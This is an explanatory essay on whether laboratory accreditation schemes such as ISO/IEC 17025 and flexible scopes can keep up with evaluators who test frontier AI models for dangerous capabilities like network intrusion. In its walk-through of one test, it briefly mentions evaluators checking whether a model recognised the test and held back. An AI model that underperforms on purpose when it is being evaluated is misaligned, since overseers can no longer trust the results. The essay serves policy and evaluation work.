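# Laboratory accreditation cycles and the pace of frontier AI models: can accreditation of AI evaluators stay current?

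## How laboratory accreditation works and what evaluators of frontier models do

Laboratory accreditation is formal confirmation by an authorised body that a laboratory is competent to do specified kinds of work. People rely on it when they need a test result but cannot judge the laboratory themselves, as when a court receives a drug test or a customs office receives a safety report on an imported kettle. An accreditation body, usually a national one, sends specialists to assess the laboratory, accredits it for a period of years and makes smaller checks, called surveillance, during that time. The accreditation cycle is the period from one full assessment to the next.

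Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Evaluators are organisations that test these models, independently of their developers, for dangerous capabilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. They include METR, a research non-profit in California, and the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government. If governments and the public are to rely on what evaluators report, someone has to vouch for the evaluators. Accreditation is the established way of doing that for laboratories, but its schedule is a problem when the systems being tested are frontier models.

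Suppose UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredits an evaluator in December 2026. Under the timetable in UKAS's *General Principles for the Assessment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2021), the first surveillance visit would come about six months later, in June 2027, with others in mid-2028 and mid-2029. The next full assessment would be in June 2030, six months before the accreditation expires. UKAS has to cover each technical activity at least once in the four years, so it may examine a particular kind of test only once. Developers release new frontier models every few months, and most of the models the evaluator will test before June 2030 do not exist yet. In December 2022, four years before the accreditation in this example, OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, which could neither browse the web nor run code. An evaluator whose methods suited that system would have had to replace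 most of them to test current models, which use tools and work for hours at a time.

### From the laboratory to the international arrangement

A laboratory is accountable to an accreditation body, which is accountable to its counterparts in other countries. A separate international standard covers each relationship.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard for laboratories. ANAB, one of several American accreditation bodies, notes that it applies to any organisation that does laboratory work, regardless of staff numbers. The standard contains no test methods and is not limited to physical measurement. The *Publications Library* of NATA, Australia's accreditation body, includes an annex on testing software products and information systems, dated February 2026. The clause list in NATA's *Policy for the transition of medico-legal drug testing accreditation* (2021) outlines the standard's requirements.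 A laboratory must protect its impartiality and its clients' confidential information, have competent people, and authorise those who develop, modify and validate methods. Separate clauses cover method validation (showing with evidence that a test measures what the laboratory takes it to measure), measurement uncertainty, the continuing validity of results, reporting, and work that goes wrong.

ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that an organisation has demonstrated its competence for specific tasks (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2017). ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2023, so the 2017 edition still applies.

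Those specific tasks make up the scope, the published list of the work that the accreditation covers. For a testing laboratory, ISO wants the scope to identify the materials or products, the characteristic under test and the tests or types of test, with techniques, methods or equipment where appropriate. An AI evaluator's scope might list large language models as the product, the ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities as the characteristic, and automated trials in a simulated network as the test. A2LA, another American accreditation body, notes that a scope need not cover everything a laboratory can do, and that the accreditation does not extend to work outside it. Someone who sees an accreditation mark on a report about biological risk would therefore have to check that the evaluator's scope includes biology. A fixed scope names exact methods, while a flexible scope lets the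 laboratory change them within stated limits without asking the accreditation body first. UKAS publishes scopes on its website but will consider requests to withhold details for reasons such as security. An evaluator of weapons-related capabilities might well need to make such a request.

The initial assessment is the most thorough check. UKAS describes an opening meeting, a detailed review of records, interviews with staff and managers, and witnessing, in which assessors watch the laboratory do its work. A lead assessor normally examines the management system, and technical assessors who know the field examine the tests. Under the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Accreditation Process* (2026), applicants may also have to test samples that the council supplies or take part in proficiency testing, in which several laboratories do the same task and an organiser compares their results. In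 most cases, A2LA requires at least one round of proficiency testing before it accredits a laboratory. The assessors write up nonconformities, meaning requirements that the laboratory does not meet, and the laboratory corrects them. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit the laboratory.

A2LA says accreditation takes a new applicant five months on average. A2LA has established programmes and assessors, so an evaluator of frontier models should probably expect longer. UKAS warns that an application in a technical area it has never accredited may require a development project, with extra cost and delay. NVLAP, the accreditation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can add new fields in only two ways under its federal regulations, published online as the eCFR's *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001).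 Either legislation mandates a programme, or someone requests one and NVLAP's chief finds a need for it after consulting interested parties.

After that, each UKAS surveillance visit may sample only part of the technical scope and part of the management system. If the scope is unchanged, the lead assessor alone can decide to maintain the accreditation. Between visits, the laboratory must report significant changes without delay. ISO's examples are changes in ownership, top management, key personnel, resources, locations and scope, plus a catch-all for other matters that can affect the laboratory's ability to meet the requirements. The named examples are all changes inside the laboratory. That suits a laboratory that tests concrete, because concrete changes little from year to year. But an AI evaluator can keep the same staff, premises and procedures and still find that its tests no longer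 work because the models have changed. Whether it would then have to tell its accreditation body depends on how one reads the catch-all.

Accreditation bodies can also carry out extraordinary assessments outside the programme in response to complaints or changes, and UKAS sometimes visits unannounced. The reassessment at the end of the cycle covers all the requirements of the standard again, but UKAS may still only sample the technical work, as long as its visits over the four years have together covered everything.

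A laboratory that falls short can lose part of its scope (reduction), face temporary restrictions on some or all of it (suspension), or lose its accreditation altogether (withdrawal). *Surveillance phase*, a guide from the German accreditation body DAkkS, lists grounds that include missing staff or facilities, repeated breaches of the standard, and deliberate deception. These sanctions are used regularly. On 26 October 2026, UKAS's *Organisations under sanction* (2026), a public list updated weekly, included a testing laboratory whose accreditation UKAS had withdrawn on 6 October. A suspended laboratory must inform affected clients.

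Accreditation bodies check one another through peer evaluation. According to A2LA, representatives of other bodies visit it for a week or more, study how it recruits, trains and monitors its assessors, and watch some of them at work. A panel from additional accreditation bodies then votes on the evaluators' report. A body that passes can sign a recognition arrangement, whose signatories treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, and must repeat the evaluation periodically. A2LA says it has partners in more than 120 countries.

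For laboratories, this arrangement used to belong to the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), whose members first signed it in November 2000. Certification bodies had a parallel arrangement under the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which began full operations on 1 January 2026, has replaced both organisations and has its own recognition arrangement. Its chair, Brahim Houla, described the transition in an April letter, NATA's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026). Existing accredited results continue to be recognised without a break, and he expects the ILAC and IAF marks to go out of use in January 2029 or later.

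### How long the cycles are

Clause 7.9 of ISO/IEC 17011 limits an accreditation cycle to five years. Within each cycle, the accreditation body must assess a sample of the scope at least every two years. It must also carry out an on-site assessment at least every two years, unless it can justify using another technique, such as a remote assessment, to achieve the same purpose. Many accreditation bodies visit every year as a matter of national practice, though the international standard does not require it.

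UKAS and the Singapore Accreditation Council follow the yearly pattern, as does Ireland's accreditation body, which plans four annual surveillance visits (INAB, 2025). NATA (2018) generally scheduled one surveillance visit in a three-year cycle. It reissued its procedures in December 2024, so the interval may have changed, although its 2021 drug-testing policy still gave three years. NVLAP accredits laboratories for one year at a time, but renewal does not always involve a visit. Assessors come before the first accreditation, during the first renewal year, and every two years after that. DAkkS sets the interval for each accredited activity according to risk, taking into account the activity's complexity and stability.

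| Accreditation body | Cycle for laboratories | Checks within the cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| International limit | At most 5 years | Part of the scope at least every 2 years; on-site assessments at most 2 years apart | ISO, 2017 |
| UKAS, Britain | 4 years | At about 6 months, then yearly | UKAS, 2021 |
| Singapore Accreditation Council | 4 years | Normally every 12 months | Singapore Accreditation Council, 2026 |
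| INAB, Ireland | Apparently 5 years: four yearly visits, then reassessment | Yearly | INAB, 2025 |
| NATA, Australia | Generally 3 years | One visit, at 18 months | NATA, 2018 |
| NVLAP, United States | Renewable terms of 1 year | On-site in the first renewal year, then every 2 years | eCFR, text of July 2026 |
| DAkkS, Germany | Within the 5-year limit | Intervals according to risk; DAkkS can shorten them | DAkkS, undated |

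It matters who visits a laboratory as well as when. Under NATA's 2018 procedures, a lead assessor carried out the surveillance visit, reviewing the whole management system and a selection of technical elements, and technical assessors took part only at the reassessment. A specialist in the laboratory's field might therefore see its work only once in 36 months. For an AI evaluator, this is the more worrying interval, because its tests can be out of date even when its management system is in order.

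Accreditation bodies already adjust the accreditation cycle to the field. NATA's 2018 edition set a four-year cycle for human pathology and a two-year cycle for facilities in its programme for the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice. In Singapore, technical assessors fully reassess medical laboratories at the end of the second year of a four-year cycle. An accreditation body could give evaluators of AI models a much shorter cycle than its other laboratories without changing ISO/IEC 17011.

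ANAB's *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022) covers organisations that certify management systems. It provides for a cycle of at most five years, with office assessments and witnessed audits at least once a year. The rules for laboratories look similar, but this yearly minimum does not apply to laboratories.

### One dangerous-capability test, step by step

Assessors observing an evaluator at work might watch a test of whether a model can break into a computer network without human help.

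The developer usually gives the evaluator access over the internet, so the evaluator sends instructions and receives responses while the model stays on the developer's machines. The evaluator may have only days or weeks to test the model before its release. It may ask for a version without the usual safety training, because testing a model that refuses to carry out attacks reveals little about whether it could. It has to take some facts on trust, such as whether the public will get the same version it tested. ISO/IEC 17025 has a rule for such cases. According to NATA's summary, the laboratory is responsible for everything in its report except information the customer provided. The laboratory must clearly mark that information and add a disclaimer if it could affect the validity of the results.

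The evaluator then gives the model tasks, often capture-the-flag exercises borrowed from security training. The evaluator hides a short string of characters on a computer, and the model proves that it got in by returning the string. Tasks range from easy ones that might need one well-known exploit to hard ones that might involve moving through a simulated company network in dozens of steps. Evaluators often have human experts attempt the same tasks so they can express difficulty as the time a skilled person needs.

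A language model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator builds a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands on a real or simulated machine, returns the output to the model, stores notes on earlier steps and allows repeated attempts. The same model can do much better with a good scaffold than with a poor one.

The scaffold is one part of elicitation, which is all the prompting, tools, training and effort used to bring out the most a model can do. Evaluators aim for the most because a determined attacker would too. The number of attempts alone can change a result substantially. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.05, that chance rises from 5% for one attempt to 64% for 20. One evaluator could therefore describe a model as nearly harmless while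 another with a larger budget describes the same model as likely to carry out an intrusion. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator failed to draw it out.

A program can check whether the model returned the right string, but staff still have to read records of the attempts. They look for broken tasks, refusals, cases where the model found the string by a route nobody intended, and signs that it recognised the test and held back. They also have to account for chance. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. That range accounts only for chance, and weak elicitation would add further error.

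Finally, the evaluator writes a report, often comparing the scores with a threshold in the developer's safety policy. ISO/IEC 17025 calls this sort of verdict a statement of conformity. To make one, the laboratory needs a decision rule for handling uncertainty when a result is close to the threshold. Unless the specification already contains such a rule, the laboratory and customer have to agree on one, and the laboratory has to consider the risk the rule carries. For dangerous capabilities, wrongly clearing a model could do far more harm than wrongly flagging it. Accreditation would not make the report public, however, because the standard requires a laboratory to keep what it learns in its work confidential unless the customer publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law requires disclosure.

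Most of this fits ISO/IEC 17025 fairly easily, but traceability is difficult. A laboratory that weighs things can trace its scales through a series of calibrations to a national standard, and NVLAP can check a laboratory's results against NIST reference materials with known properties. There is no comparable reference for skill at hacking. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and copy exactly, might serve as a shared test item, but its capabilities have no certified values. Assessors would have to rely heavily on the evaluator's own validation evidence and on their own ability to judge it.

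### Accreditation, certification and licensing

Accreditation confirms that an evaluator is competent to test. It is not a judgment of the models, and an accredited evaluator could report that a model is dangerous. ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditation bodies to ensure that laboratories do not cite their accreditation in a way that suggests approval of a product.

A body that certified a frontier model would attest that the product itself meets a set of requirements. UKAS accredits product certifiers under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065. The certifier would also need a policy on updates, since the developer can change the model the day after certification.

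Certification of a developer's management system assesses how the company is run. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, and certifiers of management systems work under ISO/IEC 17021-1. A2LA says that audits of quality management systems do not normally assess technical competence and that the auditors are not normally technical experts. A developer could hold such a certificate even if no outsider had ever tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

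A licence is permission from a government to do something that would otherwise be illegal, such as releasing a model above a certain level of capability. Licensing does not depend on accreditation, but a law can link the two. Houla's letter offers regulators a template clause requiring results to come from bodies whose accreditor has signed the recognition arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". If an AI law contained that clause, a suspension could leave a developer without a valid test report just before a release. An evaluator with outdated methods would still satisfy the clause as long as its accreditation remained in force.

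## The case for waiting until evaluation methods settle

When UKAS assesses a laboratory that tests concrete, its assessors can compare the laboratory's work with a published method that engineers have used for decades. Dangerous-capability testing has no such method, and some people conclude that accreditation should wait until it does. In a network-intrusion test, for example, an evaluator that gives a model one attempt and an evaluator that gives it 20 can reach very different conclusions about the same model. If an accreditation body accredited both, its mark would mean little. If it accepted only one practice, it would be deciding a scientific question that researchers have not resolved.

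Early accreditation could also keep a poor test in use. If an accreditation body had accredited evaluators in early 2023 to measure biological risk with multiple-choice questions about virology, regulators and buyers would have started asking for accredited results. Evaluators would then have had a commercial reason to keep the test after better ones appeared. Accreditation would probably also have made officials trust a low score more without improving the test, so the test could have misled people who did not already trust the evaluator.

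### Why the British government held back

The British government reached a similar view in September 2025. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance, the work of measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. Individuals could earn a professional certificate or join a register; firms could obtain a quality mark for a particular process, such as a bias audit or a performance test; or UKAS could accredit the firms themselves.

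DSIT preferred to start with individuals and judged the market "not yet mature enough" to get the full benefit of the other two options. Even for individuals, it thought that setting up a regulated professional body immediately might be premature.

DSIT objected to certifying processes partly for practical reasons. Certification can be slow and expensive, as firms had found under Common Criteria, an international scheme for IT security products, and assurance firms often combine several processes in a service built for one customer. DSIT also objected in principle. Best practice is still emerging, so certification "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist", and because certification is static, it would make it harder for firms to change their services as best practice improves.

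DSIT's main difficulty with accreditation was that firms in the market do such different work that it doubted anyone could easily write general requirements for them. It also found that the standards available to support accreditation were few and narrow. It suggested that accredited certification of firms' management systems might be the most feasible step in the near term. That would do little to show whether an evaluator can bring out a model's full capabilities, because auditors of management systems do not normally assess technical competence.

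These arguments apply unevenly to evaluators of frontier models. DSIT was writing about a market of more than 524 companies, whereas few organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Their work is similar enough that an accreditation body could write a programme for cyber tests alone, so variety is a much smaller obstacle. False consensus is a more serious risk for them, because their methods are newer and a mistake could help put a dangerous model on the market. DSIT criticised process certification as static. Accreditation with a fixed scope would have the same fault, but a flexible scope might avoid much of it.

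DSIT followed the roadmap by launching the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, for an initial year, to build a profession. BCS, the British professional body for computing, leads the consortium, which is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of skills and competencies, map what information assurance providers need from their clients, and raise the field's visibility and credibility. UKAS, the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the National Physical Laboratory are founding members, but the listed tasks do not include writing accreditation criteria for evaluators.

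Progress so far is modest. The trade association techUK reported in *One year on*, a notice for a September 2026 meeting, that work on the code, the framework and the information map was under way. The sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement. This may matter more for frontier evaluators in the long run, because they have no reference materials to check their results against.

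### The test standards in preparation

A laboratory's scope often refers to published test standards, so anyone waiting for agreed methods will be watching the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reported in late 2025 that two standards in the series had reached the publication stage. One of them, Part 2, is an overview that describes testing techniques and maps them to the stages of an AI system's life cycle (ISO, 2025). It would not help an assessor decide whether an evaluator had properly tested a model's hacking ability.

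Part 8 is closer to what evaluators do. Enterprise Singapore's press release *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (20 April 2026), issued with the country's media regulator, announced it as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. The standard covers benchmarking, in which testers score a system on a set of tasks, and red teaming, in which they attack it as an adversary might. More than 35 national bodies were due to discuss it in Singapore that week.

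Voting on the proposal for Part 8 closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue. Its German counterpart, DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, gives the project a start date of 12 September 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed Part 8 at stage 20.00, the point at which a committee registers a new project, although a working group had prepared a draft. ISO gave no publication date, and IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark*, a trade-press report, mentions only that ISO standards typically go through several years of review and balloting. If Part 8 took three years from its start date, it would appear in September 2028, and an accreditation programme built on it would come later. Part 8 will also be a technical specification, a form that ISO uses for subjects still under technical development.

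The proposal's text, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, supports the case for waiting in one respect, because it describes current methods as fragmented and inconsistently carried out. But its scope suggests that Part 8 will not end the wait. It covers systems that take text and return text, with examples such as chatbots, summarisation, recommendations and code generation. The risks it names include invented facts, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data. Giving a model tools and letting it work through a simulated company network for hours is a rather different kind of evaluation.

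The drafters also chose to leave out quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts. That seems sensible, because a number chosen in 2026 could be out of date by publication. But without such details, assessors could not use Part 8 to choose between the evaluator that allows one attempt and the one that allows 20. They would have a list of concerns for the evaluator to address, but would still have to judge whether its method addressed them.

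Government testers are reaching agreement faster, but that agreement is only partial. In July 2026 an international network of government institutes met in Seoul as it completed its first guidance on best practice. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members also discussed open questions and difficulties in evaluating AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. Many of the most worrying capabilities, including network intrusion, depend on this behaviour.

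### What would take the place of accreditation

Supporters of waiting can argue that, in place of accreditation, government institutes can test the models and regulators or developers can judge outside evaluators case by case.

Government testing has several advantages. An institute can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyber attacks, it does not depend on developers for fees, and it can replace a method without asking an accreditation body. Britain already has the AI Security Institute, which focuses on security risks from advanced AI. In the European Union, the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

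The EU's power to evaluate models is of limited use as a routine check. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model when the information it has obtained from the developer is insufficient, or to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and may well need them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect.

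Evaluators also have little time. The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Accreditation alone would not have given them more time. Impartiality is another problem. The AI Security Institute belongs to DSIT, which wants Britain to attract AI businesses, so foreign governments may reasonably want some outside check on its work.

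The EU also offers the clearest example of judging evaluators case by case. Developers can follow its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

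That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers of the most advanced models to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test them, in addition to their own testing. To qualify, an evaluator must meet these conditions:

- It has "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and is "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations".
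- It has "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place".
- It has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

To count as independent, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code gives indicative qualifications for evaluation teams in general, such as a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or having designed a widely used evaluation method.

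Supporters of waiting should like this approach. The Code prescribes no particular test and requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, so the standard rises as techniques improve, without anyone having to revise an accreditation scope. Evaluators must be qualified for the evaluation they are doing, rather than holding a status that lasts four years.

The problem is that the developer appoints the evaluator and makes the first judgment about whether it qualifies. The Code even defines best practice as the methods developers accept as best at a given time. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety and compliance still depend partly on developers' own criteria, and that developers do not have to disclose their choices about what counts as a conclusive evaluation.

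The Code also has two exemptions. A developer need not appoint an outside evaluator if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that already meets the Code's conditions. It is also exempt if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a developer searched seriously without a public list of competent evaluators, which accreditation would provide.

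The AI Office is still working out how to apply the criteria. On 12 June it asked for expert help in developing requirements for evaluators' qualifications and independence (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal on 15 July. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk.

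The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports the outcome of the July workshop. The AI Office intends to develop a system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. Participants received the proposal positively but raised concerns, and the office says its views may change as the field develops. The meaning of "adequately qualified" was therefore still provisional 15 months after the Code's publication.

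A scoring system would take the EU some way towards accreditation. A public authority would assess whether organisations are competent and independent, which is much of what an accreditation body does, though without site visits or peer evaluation unless the AI Office added them. If case-by-case judgment needs common criteria and a central scorer to work properly, it probably wouldn't avoid the problems of accreditation.

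### Whether accreditation needs standard methods

ISO/IEC 17025 does not require an agreed method for assessors to assess against, although the argument for waiting assumes that they need one. A laboratory may develop its own method if it validates the method as thoroughly as the intended use demands. The standard suggests several ways to validate a method, and some would suit an evaluator of AI models. The evaluator could change the prompts, scaffold or number of attempts and measure how much the results changed. It could also test an open-weight model that other evaluators had tested and compare results.

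People also agree more about what makes an evaluation good than the lack of standard methods suggests. The Code gives examples of how to show that an evaluation is sound, such as using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating runs under different conditions, and inspecting the model's outputs in detail. Charnock and colleagues cite the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. Assessors could use criteria like these without deciding which hacking exercise is best.

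Accountants already work this way to some extent. Esther Mallowah, ICAEW's head of technology policy, says in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that assurance providers can apply existing standards to AI, such as ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard. She adds that whether this is enough still needs debate.

An intrusion test is supposed to show what a capable attacker could do with the model, but evaluators have few real attacks to compare it with. This problem is the best reason for caution, and it has no easy fix. Evaluators can show that their results are repeatable and still be wrong about the danger. Assessors would then be judging an argument about validity with no measurement to settle it, and readers of the report might assume that accreditation had settled it.

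Waiting to accredit evaluators doesn't remove the difficulty of working with unsettled methods, because unaccredited evaluators and government institutes face it too. Much of ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't depend on settled methods, so assessors could already check an evaluator's impartiality, staff and record-keeping.

Delay also has drawbacks for people who rely on evaluations. If two evaluators disagree about the same model, a ministry or an insurer has no independent sign of which is more competent. DSIT found that the quality of services on the British market was unclear, and that no organisation with UKAS accreditation had issued any of the existing certifications in AI assurance. Meanwhile, techUK reports that investors, insurers and procurement teams increasingly want evidence of assurance. Without accreditation, they will probably rely on an evaluator's reputation or on the developer's choice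 of evaluator. Reputation favours organisations that are already well known, and developers have an incentive to choose lenient evaluators.

The wait also has no clear end. DSIT did not say how mature the market would have to be before it reconsidered accreditation, and methods for testing frontier models may not settle while the models keep changing. Supporters of waiting would have a stronger case if they named a condition for ending it. For example, they could propose waiting until several evaluators, working separately on the same open-weight model, reach compatible estimates of what it can do, a comparison that evaluators could run now without accreditation.

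## The case for accrediting an evaluator's ability to change its methods

Accreditation bodies already offer laboratories a flexible scope, for which they assess how a laboratory develops and validates its methods instead of approving each new one. The argument for waiting rests on the assumption that they would judge particular methods. An accreditation body that offered a flexible scope to evaluators of frontier models could let them decide whether a model should get one attempt or 20, as long as they had a good reason for the choice and had measured how much it affected the result.

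Supporters can also argue that a fixed scope might do harm. Suppose an evaluator builds a better scaffold a week before it tests a new model. With a fixed scope, it could use the old scaffold and issue an accredited report, or use the new one and leave the accreditation mark off. A regulator that insisted on accredited results would get results from the old scaffold, which would probably underestimate what the model can do. Accreditation would then have made the evaluation worse, and underestimating a model's capabilities is more dangerous than overestimating them.

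Nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal for giving evaluators of frontier models flexible scopes. UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) introduces two bulletins, but they cover the use of AI by organisations that UKAS already accredits and add no requirements. Anyone making the case has to rely on rules that accreditation bodies wrote for chemists, microbiologists and engineers.

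### How a flexible scope works

ISO/IEC 17011 defines a flexible scope as one that allows an organisation "to make changes in methodology and other parameters which fall within the competence" that the accreditation body has confirmed. EA (2023), the association of European accreditation bodies, justifies this flexibility by distinguishing a list of the tests a laboratory can do from a description of its ability to apply its knowledge to new ones. EA does not want the list's limitations to determine what an accreditation body accredits.

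ILAC's *Guidelines for describing Scope of Accreditation* (2024) adds that a flexible scope groups tests that call on the same competence. No accreditation body has to offer flexible scopes, but one that does must have a documented procedure for managing them. For testing laboratories, ILAC describes four kinds of freedom:

- **Materials or products.** A laboratory that measures cadmium in fruit products starts measuring it in vegetable products.
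- **Characteristics.** The same laboratory moves from cadmium to other trace elements.
- **Performance.** It changes the range or uncertainty of a measurement.
- **Methods.** It adopts a method equivalent to one it already uses, such as another standards body's procedure for testing welds with ultrasound.

Global Accreditation Cooperation is reissuing under its own name the documents it inherited from ILAC and IAF. UKAS (2026) lists more than 20 documents reissued in about a month without substantive changes, so ILAC's approach to flexible scopes will probably continue after the merger.

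EA's rules are mandatory for any member that offers flexible scopes. To get a flexible scope, a laboratory must show that it has a design process for working out what a new test must achieve, developing the test, and checking that the test achieves it. The Belgian rules, BELAC's *Accreditation Certificate and Corresponding Scope of Accreditation* (2025), require the process to end in a "go/no go" decision.

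The laboratory makes that decision itself. Under UKAS's policy (2019), the laboratory's management authorises particular people to develop, validate and approve methods, and tells UKAS when those people change. (UKAS's publications list (2026) shows a second edition from November 2024, so some details may differ now.) INAB's *Flexible scope for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* (2024) requires a designated manager for the system and a deputy. A decision that used to involve outside assessors therefore rests with a few members of staff. In a small evaluator, the engineer who built a scaffold could easily be the only person able to judge it, so assessors would need to check for that.

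The laboratory still has to validate each new method as thoroughly as under a fixed scope. In Italy, Accredia's *Requirements for Accreditation with Flexible Scope* (2022) makes the laboratory specify which aspects of a method's performance it will measure and what values it will accept. UKAS asks for a file showing how the laboratory developed the method, why it made the change, how it weighed the risks and who was responsible for each step, in enough detail that an outsider could follow events from the file alone. INAB normally also expects a good result in proficiency testing, though it exempts some small changes and has a separate policy for when no suitable testing round is available.

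INAB allows a laboratory to validate a method while using it on a customer's sample, as long as the laboratory finishes the validation before it issues the report. An evaluator with only a week's access to a model might depend on this rule.

After approving a method, the laboratory adds it to a list of what it currently does under the flexible scope. EA wants each entry to be at least as detailed as it would be in a fixed scope, and the list to be available on request unless there is a good reason to withhold it. INAB requires laboratories to make the list public. In Italy, testing laboratories enter each test in a publicly searchable database on Accredia's website. BTTG's *Flexible Scope Accreditation List* (2026), kept by a British testing company, is one page long and contains only one test, a tumbler test added on 23 February 2026.

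Assessors review changes after the laboratory has made them. Before each visit, UKAS asks for a list of what the laboratory has done under its flexible scope, and at the visit assessors examine the records for a sample of the changes. BELAC's assessors choose their sample partly by technical complexity and by how serious the consequences of poor work would be. INAB reviews the year's list at its annual visit and, if satisfied, moves the tests to the fixed scope. That last step would be odd for an AI evaluator, because many of those tests might already be obsolete.

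The obvious weakness is that assessors may find a fault too late. If an evaluator approves a faulty scaffold in January and assessors find the fault in November, the model may have been on the market for most of the year. UKAS can withdraw the flexibility or suspend the accreditation, and the laboratory must write to every customer directly affected, but none of these steps recalls the model. UKAS can check sooner by asking for the records of the first changes a laboratory makes, and between visits it can pick any change and request the validation file. For a dangerous-capability test, an accreditation body should probably use these powers routinely.

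### One evaluator, two scopes

Fellgate is a fictional British evaluator that tests whether models can break into computer networks. UKAS could describe its work in either of these ways:

| Part of the entry | Fixed scope | Flexible scope |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Large language models, reached through the developer's programming interface | Large language models, with or without tools |
| Characteristic | Share of the 60 tasks in set NI-2 solved within 10 attempts | Ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities in software and networks |
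| Technique | Automated trials in a simulated network | Automated trials in a simulated network |
| Method | Procedure CY-03, revision 4, with scaffold 2.1 | Procedures that Fellgate has developed and validated under its procedure DV-01, as shown in its public list |
| What Fellgate may change by itself | Nothing | Tasks, scaffolds, prompts, tools, and the number and length of attempts |

Under the fixed scope, Fellgate has to apply for an extension before it can replace scaffold 2.1 and still call the result accredited. UKAS acknowledges that extensions can take too long for laboratories to respond promptly to their market. A broader fixed scope would help. BELAC normally leaves version numbers out of its scopes and can approve limited changes without a prior assessment, and UKAS can agree some leeway within a fixed scope. In practice, a well-written fixed scope may therefore differ little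 from a narrow flexible one.

Under the flexible scope, Fellgate's head of methods opens a file and sets the criteria for accepting the new scaffold. Staff then run both scaffolds on the same 60 tasks with the same open-weight model. Suppose the model solves 16 tasks with both scaffolds, two with only the old one and 11 with only the new one, for totals of 18 with the old scaffold and 27 with the new. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to two would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

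Fellgate also has to show that the scaffold is not doing the hacking itself. Fellgate repeats the tasks with a much weaker model, which should solve almost none, and staff read the records of the successful attempts. A colleague who did not build the scaffold reviews the file and approves the change. Fellgate then adds the scaffold to its list and tells UKAS within the agreed period. All of this could take a few days.

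**A new task set.** After a year, the best models solve nearly all 60 tasks, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. The fixed scope names the task set as part of the characteristic, so a new set counts as a new test and Fellgate has to apply again. Under the flexible scope, Fellgate can change the set without applying again, much as the chemist could move from cadmium to other trace elements. Human experts check that each new task is solvable and record how long they take. Staff search for published solutions that a model might have seen in training, and run a few open-weight models on both sets so that readers can relate the new scores to the old ones. If Fellgate finds no proficiency testing to join, it could exchange tasks with another evaluator and compare results.

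Some new tasks would be harder to classify. A task that involves attacking a power station's control systems instead of an office network would use the same technique, but Fellgate's staff may not understand the equipment. ILAC expects the accreditation body to define what counts as a new competence, so Fellgate would want UKAS to do so before a developer is waiting for a result.

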